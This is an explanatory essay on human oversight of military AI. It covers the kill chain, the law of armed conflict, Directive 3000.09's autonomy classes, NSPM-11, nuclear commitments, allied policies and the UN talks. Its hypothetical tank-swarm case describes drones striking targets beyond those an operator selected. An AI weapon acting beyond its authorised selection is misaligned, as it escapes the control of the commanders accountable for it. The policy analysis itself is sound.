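# Human oversight of military AI and the training of people to design it responsibly

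## What is military AI, and what does human oversight of it mean?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and defence ministries, for tasks ranging from steering weapons to sorting paperwork. Human oversight means the ways people authorise, monitor, correct or stop an AI system and answer for what it does. Oversight matters for armed drones that find and attack targets on their own, which are mainly what the public debate is about. But much military AI is not used in weapons, and some of the hardest questions about oversight arise with software that only makes suggestions.

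Weapons that select their own targets predate the current debate about them. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The newer V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it), can reportedly choose and attack targets with no radio link. It is uncertain how autonomous such weapons have become. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes the V2U as fully autonomous but also says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single machine.

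Decision support systems recommend or rank options, such as possible targets, for a person to decide on. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. Journalists at +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on AI-generated target lists. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and disputed the journalists' figures, but in both accounts a person approved the strikes.

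Militaries use general-purpose language models, the kind behind public chatbots, for planning and analysis. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, makes it policy to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced models "without delay". Some suppliers want to go further. Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks alongside human staff.

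Military AI also includes office tools. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is starting a pilot programme in which AI will help manage the classification of sensitive documents. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the Pentagon's new procedures for writing software with AI's help, in force since 8 September. Compared with a drone, these tools are mostly harmless. But the risk depends on how a tool is used. The same language model might tidy a supply report and summarise intelligence on a suspected enemy position, and that summary can lead to a strike.

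### One possible target, from sighting to strike

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. A common version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The possible target might be, for example, a truck that is under some trees and may be carrying a rocket launcher.

- **Find.** Software scanning drone video marks the truck. An analyst can dismiss the mark or ask for a closer look. The analyst has much less chance of noticing a launcher that the software failed to mark.
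- **Fix.** Staff establish exactly where the truck is and what it is. Here they can check the mark against evidence that owes nothing to the same software, such as a patrol's report.
- **Track.** A drone follows the truck, which may drive into a village or pick up passengers. The software may also lose it behind a barn and resume with a different truck, so somebody has to confirm that it is still the same one.
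- **Target.** Staff choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, a lawyer advises, and the commander approves, refuses or waits. Most people have this moment in mind when they talk about human oversight. By now, though, software may have shaped everything in front of the commander.
- **Engage.** The weapon flies. With a working radio link the operator may be able to call it off until shortly before impact. If jamming cuts the link, the outcome depends on what somebody programmed beforehand.
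- **Assess.** Analysts look at what the weapon hit. If the truck was carrying timber, the people who run the software need to know.

In Ukraine, even a strike by one drone on one target involves three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, offers draft procedures for a serious human check at the targeting step. The operator would read out the recommendation, the software's confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising anything. Riskier strikes would need a second officer's agreement. A legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". That question seems the most useful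 of these checks, because a reviewer who has only the machine's output can do little more than repeat it.

Human oversight does not guarantee a right answer. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts pointed to an approaching enemy, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the shot, which went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He uses the incident to argue for keeping people in lethal decisions in close ground combat, but grants that AI might have flagged contradictions in the reports that day and that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings such as the open ocean. The incident supports his argument only in part. Human judgment failed to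 prevent the mistake, but it meant that someone understood what had happened and answered for it.

### The law that applies at every step

The law of armed conflict governs all six steps, and most of it long predates AI. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be something else. Under command responsibility, superiors answer for violations by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish.

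The main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Articles 86 and 87 deal with commanders. The United States has not ratified it, but much of the same law binds all states as customary law.

These duties fall on people and require different kinds of judgment. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical AI recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. That number is relevant to distinction because it indicates that the truck is probably a launcher, but it doesn't measure whether destroying the launcher justifies the likely deaths in the house next door. Command responsibility is also difficult to apply to AI because it was developed for human subordinates, whom a commander can train, order and punish. Responsibility for what a drone does therefore has to rest with whoever designed, approved or sent it.

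### Three levels of autonomy

The US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, but the definitions at the centre of the public debate come from the 2023 text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which classifies weapons by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these classes to the more familiar terms human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

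| Class | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks an individual target or a specific target group | Varies; a "fire and forget" missile needs no more help | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watches and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
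| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | None needed | Out of the loop |

The loop terms match the weapon categories only roughly. Being in the loop usually means that a person approves each action, but a semi-autonomous weapon may strike several vehicles after a single human decision, provided they belong to the group the operator selected. A supervised weapon is legally a kind of autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one, even though an operator can stop it.

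Even senior officers can misunderstand US policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the general in charge of Army Futures Command said that a human must be part of any decision that has a lethal effect on a person, and that he thought this was well within current policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects him, explaining that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The directive's key definition referred to intervention by "a human operator" in the 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, but the 2023 version says only "an operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* highlights this change, though the practical effect looks small because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

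A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapon systems. It therefore excludes a decision support system that picks out the truck and ranks it first, as long as a person then selects the truck for the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that if software fuses the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and determines when to strike, it is selecting the targets, so the definition should cover it as well as the munition. This argument is strong for software that can send a strike order by itself. It is weaker where a person still decides, because the concern is then whether that person really decides anything, which a new definition would not settle.

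### Why the Altius has no fixed class

The Altius 600 is a loitering munition from the American firm Anduril. Breaking Defense's *Meet Anduril's new loitering munitions* (2022) introduced it as part of the company's first weapons programme. When linked to Anduril's Lattice software, the 600 and the larger 700 can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a group under one operator. The company has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But it would be semi-autonomous if used as Anduril's chief executive described in a 2023 interview. According to Just Security, the chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort.

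The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon *is intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself, but whose owners intend it to engage only those an operator has selected, fits both definitions.

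The directive's approval rules mostly settle the overlap by intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the special senior review only if its makers intend it to have no autonomous mode, and commanders may not switch a weapon to autonomous use without approval. A weapon's class therefore depends on permission as well as engineering. This makes sense as policy, since a weapon that always waits for its operator poses different risks from one that does not, but it means outsiders cannot tell a weapon's class by looking at it. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya against retreating forces without any data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this, and examining the drone alone could not show who is right.

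### The tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case where a weapon might change class in mid-flight. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. At launch the swarm is semi-autonomous, because an operator has chosen a specific target group, and the directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of one. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one.

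If a reconnaissance drone has followed every tank and passed on the tanks' positions, the answer is fairly easy, because the swarm would still be attacking the tanks that the operator chose, even though they are further apart.

If contact was lost, the drones have to search for the tanks the operator chose, and they need something to match their findings against. If they match by type of tank, which is the obvious criterion, they are selecting their own targets, because the directive expressly excludes a type, such as a particular model of tank, from counting as a specific target group. By the directive's definition, the swarm has then become an autonomous weapon, even though nobody changed a setting. Confining the swarm to a box on the map does not solve this, because the box only limits where it may strike and the operator chose particular tanks. The box may also contain a tank from another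 unit, a wreck with civilians sheltering behind it or, in a war where both armies drive the same model, one of the brigade's own tanks.

Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement in line with the commander's intentions as to time, area and other constraints must end it or get more input from the operator. Whether a scattered formation triggers that rule depends on what the commander meant. If the order was "destroy that formation before it reaches the bridge" rather than "destroy the tanks in that valley", the same attack could go from complying to violating it, or the reverse. The stricter reading, on which losing track of the tanks ends the original selection, seems better. But drones that are being jammed cannot contact the operator, so under this reading they would have to give up, and a commander who has just lost the use of a swarm this way will want a looser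 rule next time.

If the search goes ahead and the drones hit an unlawful target, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the first target would be responsible, according to Just Security. The article calls on the Pentagon to define how tightly bounded a target group must be.

### Judgment or control

The directive sets one general standard for all three classes: weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that the right level varies between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who studies an area and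 rules out civilian radars before launching a drone like the Harpy may have exercised all the judgment the standard requires by the time it takes off.

Many states and campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states backed a joint statement supporting it in September 2025. Dozens of countries have shown interest in a treaty that, as Human Rights Watch (2023) describes it, would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and would regulate the rest to ensure that humans always keep such control. Britain has used "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another.

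"Appropriate" human judgment and "meaningful" human control are different standards, though some sources stress their similarity. The Cove treats the American, British and NATO wordings as closely related and based on the same body of law, and Just Security finds "meaningful" as ambiguous as "appropriate". But a commander can finish exercising judgment at launch, whereas control suggests some influence over what happens afterwards. "Appropriate" could also in principle permit very little human involvement in some settings, while "meaningful" implies a minimum, even if nobody has agreed what it is.

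*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understood what it could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

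In the swarm example, the commander wanted the formation destroyed because it threatened a bridge. One tank has now broken down, and its crew is standing beside it with raised hands. The reason for attacking that tank is gone, and there is a strong legal reason not to. If the drones would still dive at it, the swarm fails tracking. If the commander believed that the drones would turn back once the formation broke up, and the engineer who knew they wouldn't had no idea that anyone would use them this way, the swarm also fails tracing, because no one knew both how the drones would behave and how they would be used.

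The account is attractive because neither condition depends on whether a person approves each shot. A person who approves strikes every few seconds without understanding where they come from is in the loop, but the tracing condition may still not be met. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles may satisfy both conditions if the captain knows how it behaves and has checked the surrounding sea. But the account sets no threshold for meeting the conditions. Designers, commanders and lawyers can have conflicting reasons, and the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons a test engineer should test for, or how often the system may fail to respond to them.

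### Bans, conditions and built-in features

Whatever the standard, a limit has to take some definite form, and the forms work differently.

A ban rules out a use entirely. NSPM-11, for example, forbids the national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. The United States has no ban on autonomous weapons. A ban's scope depends on its wording. A ban on *unlawful* surveillance does not restrict lawful surveillance, including any that a later statute permits.

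A condition allows a use only after someone has taken a required step. For example, the directive requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons and requires the services to certify that operators are trained. Conditions identify who is responsible for a decision, but they can also become a formality. The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

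A built-in feature is part of the machine. The directive calls for clear ways to switch functions on and off, and for weapons that break off an attack or request further instructions when they cannot do what the commander intended. NSPM-11 calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A built-in feature can work even when nobody remembers the policy, but it has to withstand jamming and bad data, and whoever controls the software can remove it.

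The form of a limit affects how easily it can be removed. The operator of the Altius, for example, reportedly makes the final decision to attack. If the software cannot attack a recognised target without the operator's consent, that limit is a feature, and removing it takes engineering work. If the software can attack without consent but a standing order tells crews not to use that capability, the limit ends when the order is withdrawn.

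## What limits do current rules place on military AI?

Few rules on military AI forbid anything outright. The law of armed conflict binds every state but has no provisions specific to AI. The rules governments have written for AI mostly set conditions, such as approvals and tests, and most are policies that the same governments can change on their own authority. The United States has published the most detailed set in Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise in June 2026.

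A hypothetical weapon makes the rules easier to compare. An army wants a loitering munition that can search a 10 km by 10 km area of countryside for up to two hours. It looks for mobile rocket launchers and dives into the first vehicle it identifies as one. Because the army expects jamming, the weapon has no radio link, so no one can see the target beforehand or call off the strike. Under the directive's definitions, it is an autonomous weapon without supervision.

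### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The latest public version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, including physical attacks and non-kinetic ones such as jamming. It does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also leaves out any system that is not a weapon.

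All the weapons it covers must meet general requirements. The services must test them under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and which actions are left to them. Any AI in these weapons must also follow the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

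"Governable" means, among other things, that the Pentagon can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can switch off the launcher hunter in flight, so it would have to detect its own faults and abort. The directive seems to allow this, since it lets a weapon end an engagement by itself when it cannot stay within the commander's limits.

The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, but it defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and gives no figure. If one in fifty of the vehicles the munition attacks turns out to be a fuel tanker, the officials reviewing the weapon have to decide whether that is too many.

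### Two rounds of approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. For a large programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

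In the first round, officials mostly review plans. They check that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that the way it chooses targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For the launcher hunter, they might ask what it would do if a crane lorry of about the right length drove into the square.

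By the second round, tests must have shown how the weapon performs and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. The full legal review must be complete.

"Fielding" means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. The definition applies however the Pentagon acquired the weapon, so a weapon called a prototype still needs the review if troops use it in war.

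An approved weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if a change takes it outside what the officials approved. The change may be to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures its makers expect. For a drone whose software changes every few weeks, this rule could matter more than the original approval. Retraining the launcher hunter on better pictures of the same launchers would probably be within the approval, but teaching it to attack supply lorries would not. Cases between those two depend on whether the new version "substantially" differs from the approved one. A working group of officials advises on such questions when a service asks, so the service developing the weapon first has to judge whether to ask.

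### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
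- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target "materiel", meaning equipment. They cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, but not a sentry gun that fires at people climbing a fence, even though both are defensive. The launcher hunter is neither supervised nor defensive, so it would need both rounds of review.

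An exempt weapon still has to pass the ordinary tests and a legal review, and officials should document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. As the directive is written, though, a waiver lifts only the senior review and its checklist, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain.

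Congress has added some reporting requirements. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces a provision for fiscal 2026 that requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of waivers. The Congressional Research Service lists another provision, which requires yearly reports to the defence committees until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public learns much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped the review, or how strict the review is.

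The directive bans no type of weapon. When the Pentagon issued the current text, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Reviewers can refuse a particular weapon, and the directive's flow chart includes that outcome. But they may also approve one that seeks out and attacks people without supervision, provided it meets the conditions and complies with the law.

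### The 2024 rules that no longer apply

For about a year and a half, the United States had a list of forbidden uses of AI. The list was in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, a companion to National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the memorandum applied mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

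The framework prohibited agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also barred them from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained staff who were responsible for the estimates.

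For other uses it classed as high-impact, the framework required agencies to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators, keep people overseeing it and list the uses in a yearly inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these steps.

The rule on casualty estimates partly filled the directive's largest gap by covering software that informs a strike but is not itself a weapon. The framework named the uses that most worried its drafters, but several of its prohibitions covered only "unlawful" conduct or, like the casualty-estimate rule, stopped applying once an agency met certain conditions.

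### What NSPM-11 put in their place

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The opening section of NSPM-11 supports that description, since it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI.

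The new policy has four pillars. *Adoption* means finding missions where AI would help and removing unnecessary barriers to its deployment. *Adaptation* means using commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customising or building systems where those are unsuitable. *Assurance* means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable a system that troops depend on. *Accountability* means that agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and that commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

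The accountability pillar is mainly about the rights of Americans and does not mention targeting or civilians abroad. The memorandum mentions "appropriate human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

Of the White House's requirements, the closest to a rule on human oversight is that systems be controllable. A system is controllable if its operation and results can be observed and it can be corrected when necessary. This is a sensible engineering goal, but it does not specify who must monitor the system or whether correction must come before any harm. An army that studied the wreckage after each flight of the launcher hunter and then fixed the software could argue that the weapon was controllable. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon is stricter, because the operator must be able to stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

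The old framework ended on the day the president signed the memorandum, which leaves most of the detail to later documents. Within 90 days, officials were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and an update to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must then review every year. Standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum were due within 120 days.

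### No published revision so far

The 90-day period ended on 3 September 2026. As of 5 December, no revised directive appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed.

In January 2023, by contrast, the Pentagon briefed reporters and announced its revised text the same day. Its announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, presented the update as a sign of commitment to being a "transparent global leader". This time the Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text without releasing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Some members of Congress may therefore know more than the public.

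In the meantime, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, and it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes helping to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". If many of these are autonomous weapons, four senior officials will have a large number to review, which would give the Pentagon a practical reason to delegate or narrow the review.

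### The argument over a quick rewrite

A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with objections. His letter warns that an update that significantly weakens safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). If an American weapon killed people in a country that hosts American forces, that country might restrict the use of its bases or airspace. An adversary would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

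This argument could hold even if autonomous weapons make no more mistakes than soldiers do, because a weapon could be more accurate than a soldier under ordinary conditions and still be easier to fool on purpose, especially if every copy shares the same flaw. The letter does not oppose all change, but it questions whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. It also asks whether the Pentagon has told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and who is responsible for limiting civilian harm.

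The American privacy group EPIC argues more broadly, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while its real purpose is to speed up deployment. The memorandum does require agencies to respect those rights. But like most presidential orders of its kind, it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, so compliance depends largely on the agencies themselves.

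There are also good arguments for revising the directive. An essay from INSS, a research institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University, calls it good and necessary but insufficient given recent progress in AI. The changes that CSIS and Just Security want, which are to cover kill-chain software and define target groups more tightly, would also require a revision. The White House bases its case mainly on speed, saying that competitors are fielding such systems and that bureaucracy has kept useful tools from American troops.

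These arguments support different changes to the directive, so describing both as "updating" it understates the disagreement. Expanding the definition to include kill-chain software would require senior review of more systems and delay their fielding. A revision designed for speed would exempt more systems from review or let lower-ranking officials approve them.

There is a strong case for some revision, but a much weaker one for doing it in 90 days. Three months may be enough to change who signs a form, but redefining a weapon is harder because the new definition has to work for missiles, drones and targeting software. The 2023 update, which Horowitz called "not a major policy change", came ten years after the original. With the yearly reviews that NSPM-11 requires, the Pentagon could have made the easy changes first. Congress may also step in, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules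 on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Nuclear launch

States agree more widely about AI's role in nuclear weapons decisions than about any other military use of AI. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Peru and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then published this spoken understanding, but it was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance.

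In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The policy survived NSPM-11 because a president cannot rescind a statute, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty for ignoring it. The explicit prohibition in the 2024 framework is gone, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

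The commitments also differ in how much they cover. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports a hundred incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide orders a launch. The launch is consistent with the wording Biden and Xi agreed on, because a human made the decision. It might still break the American promise of 2022, which also covered actions critical to *informing* the decision, such as verifying the warning. The broader wording is more useful, since a president who has only a false warning to go on has little real control. The statute mainly concerns safeguards and carrying out the decision, so it does not clearly replace the framework's provisions on the information that comes before the decision.

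In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. More than a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and several other nuclear-armed states voted against it. The vote suggests that nuclear-armed states would rather write their own promises of human control than accept a definition from other states.

Few presidents or premiers who hold the power to launch nuclear weapons want to give it up, which probably makes it easier for them to promise to keep a human in control. The same promise is much harder to make about drones, because a drone that depends on a human operator can be lost if its signal is jammed.

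### What allies have promised

Britain's policy is deliberately flexible. *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a 2022 policy paper, seeks "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove. This might mean watching a screen, or setting limits before launch and not intervening afterwards. The involvement that suits a warship facing missiles in open sea would not suit a drone over a town. This flexibility avoids requiring someone to press a button when doing so adds nothing, but it leaves the Ministry of Defence to judge for itself whether the involvement was enough.

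NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Other principles cover lawfulness, explainability, reliability, bias and the ability to switch a system off. The wording emphasizes who is responsible for a result more than what that person could have done to prevent it, so an officer may be clearly responsible for a munition that nobody could have recalled.

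Australia has not adopted a comparable formula. It did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in September 2025, and The Cove describes Australia's position in the UN talks as permissive and in line with those of its AUKUS partners, Britain and the United States. In 2019 Australia told the other states in those talks that it relies on a "system of control", a series of safeguards from design and legal review through training to the rules for each operation. This approach is realistic because no single check catches everything, but its weakness is that each person in the series can assume that someone else checked carefully.

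The United States has also tried to spread its own approach abroad. In November 2023 the State Department published its Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. Much of it resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration is not legally binding, but endorsing states say they will conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems, train personnel not to trust the systems too much, and be able to disengage any that behave in unintended ways. An earlier draft included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version does not.

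A series of international summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) has produced similar documents, none of them binding. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a more detailed blueprint, which included human control of nuclear weapons. About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The largest military powers seem to have become less willing to make even voluntary promises in this forum.

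### The UN talks

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, its members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Before the meeting, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that it could lay the basis for a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. As the conference opened, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the two countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules.

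The conference ended on 21 November with states agreeing to keep working "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. More than 100 states had wanted new law, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had sought a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

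News organisations described this result very differently. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story, emphasised that the talks would continue, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered down. The Guardian blamed Russian objections, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States. The gloomier accounts seem more accurate, because states agreed to write something but left open whether it would be binding, the question that divided them most.

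Besides wanting to keep its options open, the United States has a humanitarian argument for its position. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the government argued that automated targeting can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians, which means a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. That could be true of some weapons, particularly those that aim at equipment far from any town. The argument is stronger against a total ban than against binding limits on where and for how long such weapons may search for targets.

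Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined.

### The launcher hunter under each set of rules

Suppose now that the army wants to send the launcher hunter on its two-hour search over farmland with two villages in it.

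| Rules | Are they binding? | What they would require |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, on all states | Good grounds to expect that what it attacks will be a military target, feasible precautions, and no excessive civilian harm |
| Weapon review under Additional Protocol I | Yes, on parties, including Britain and Australia; the US reviews weapons under its own policy | A legal check before the army adopts the weapon |
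| Directive 3000.09 | On the Pentagon, which can change it | Two rounds of senior approval or a waiver, plus testing, training and legal review |
| British policy | On the defence ministry, which can change it | A judgment that setting the area, time and target type is enough human involvement here |
| NATO principles | No; a political commitment | A clearly responsible person, and appropriate judgment and care |
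| Australia's "system of control" | No, apart from the legal duties within it | Safeguards at each stage, with no fixed minimum at any one of them |
| Political Declaration | No | Senior oversight, testing, training, and a way to disengage, which the munition would have to do by itself |
| REAIM documents | No | Human responsibility in general terms |
| UN talks | No rules yet | Nothing so far; a treaty requiring meaningful human control might forbid the flight or shrink the square |

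None of the AI-specific rules now in force clearly forbids this flight, but the law of armed conflict might. If a launcher parks beside a school in one of the villages, the munition may recognise the launcher but not the school, and nobody can intervene. A commander who expected this and launched the munition anyway would probably break the rules on precautions, and perhaps the rule on proportionality. The same flight over empty desert could well be lawful.

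The directive adds an earlier check. Unless someone has obtained a waiver, senior officials must ask beforehand how the munition distinguishes a launcher from a lorry and what it does near civilians. They have more time than the American commander, who has to make a judgement about the villages on the day, perhaps under fire. The other documents call for care, responsibility or oversight, but none names the officials who must approve the weapon before an army may use it.

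## Can the companies that supply AI limit how a military uses it?

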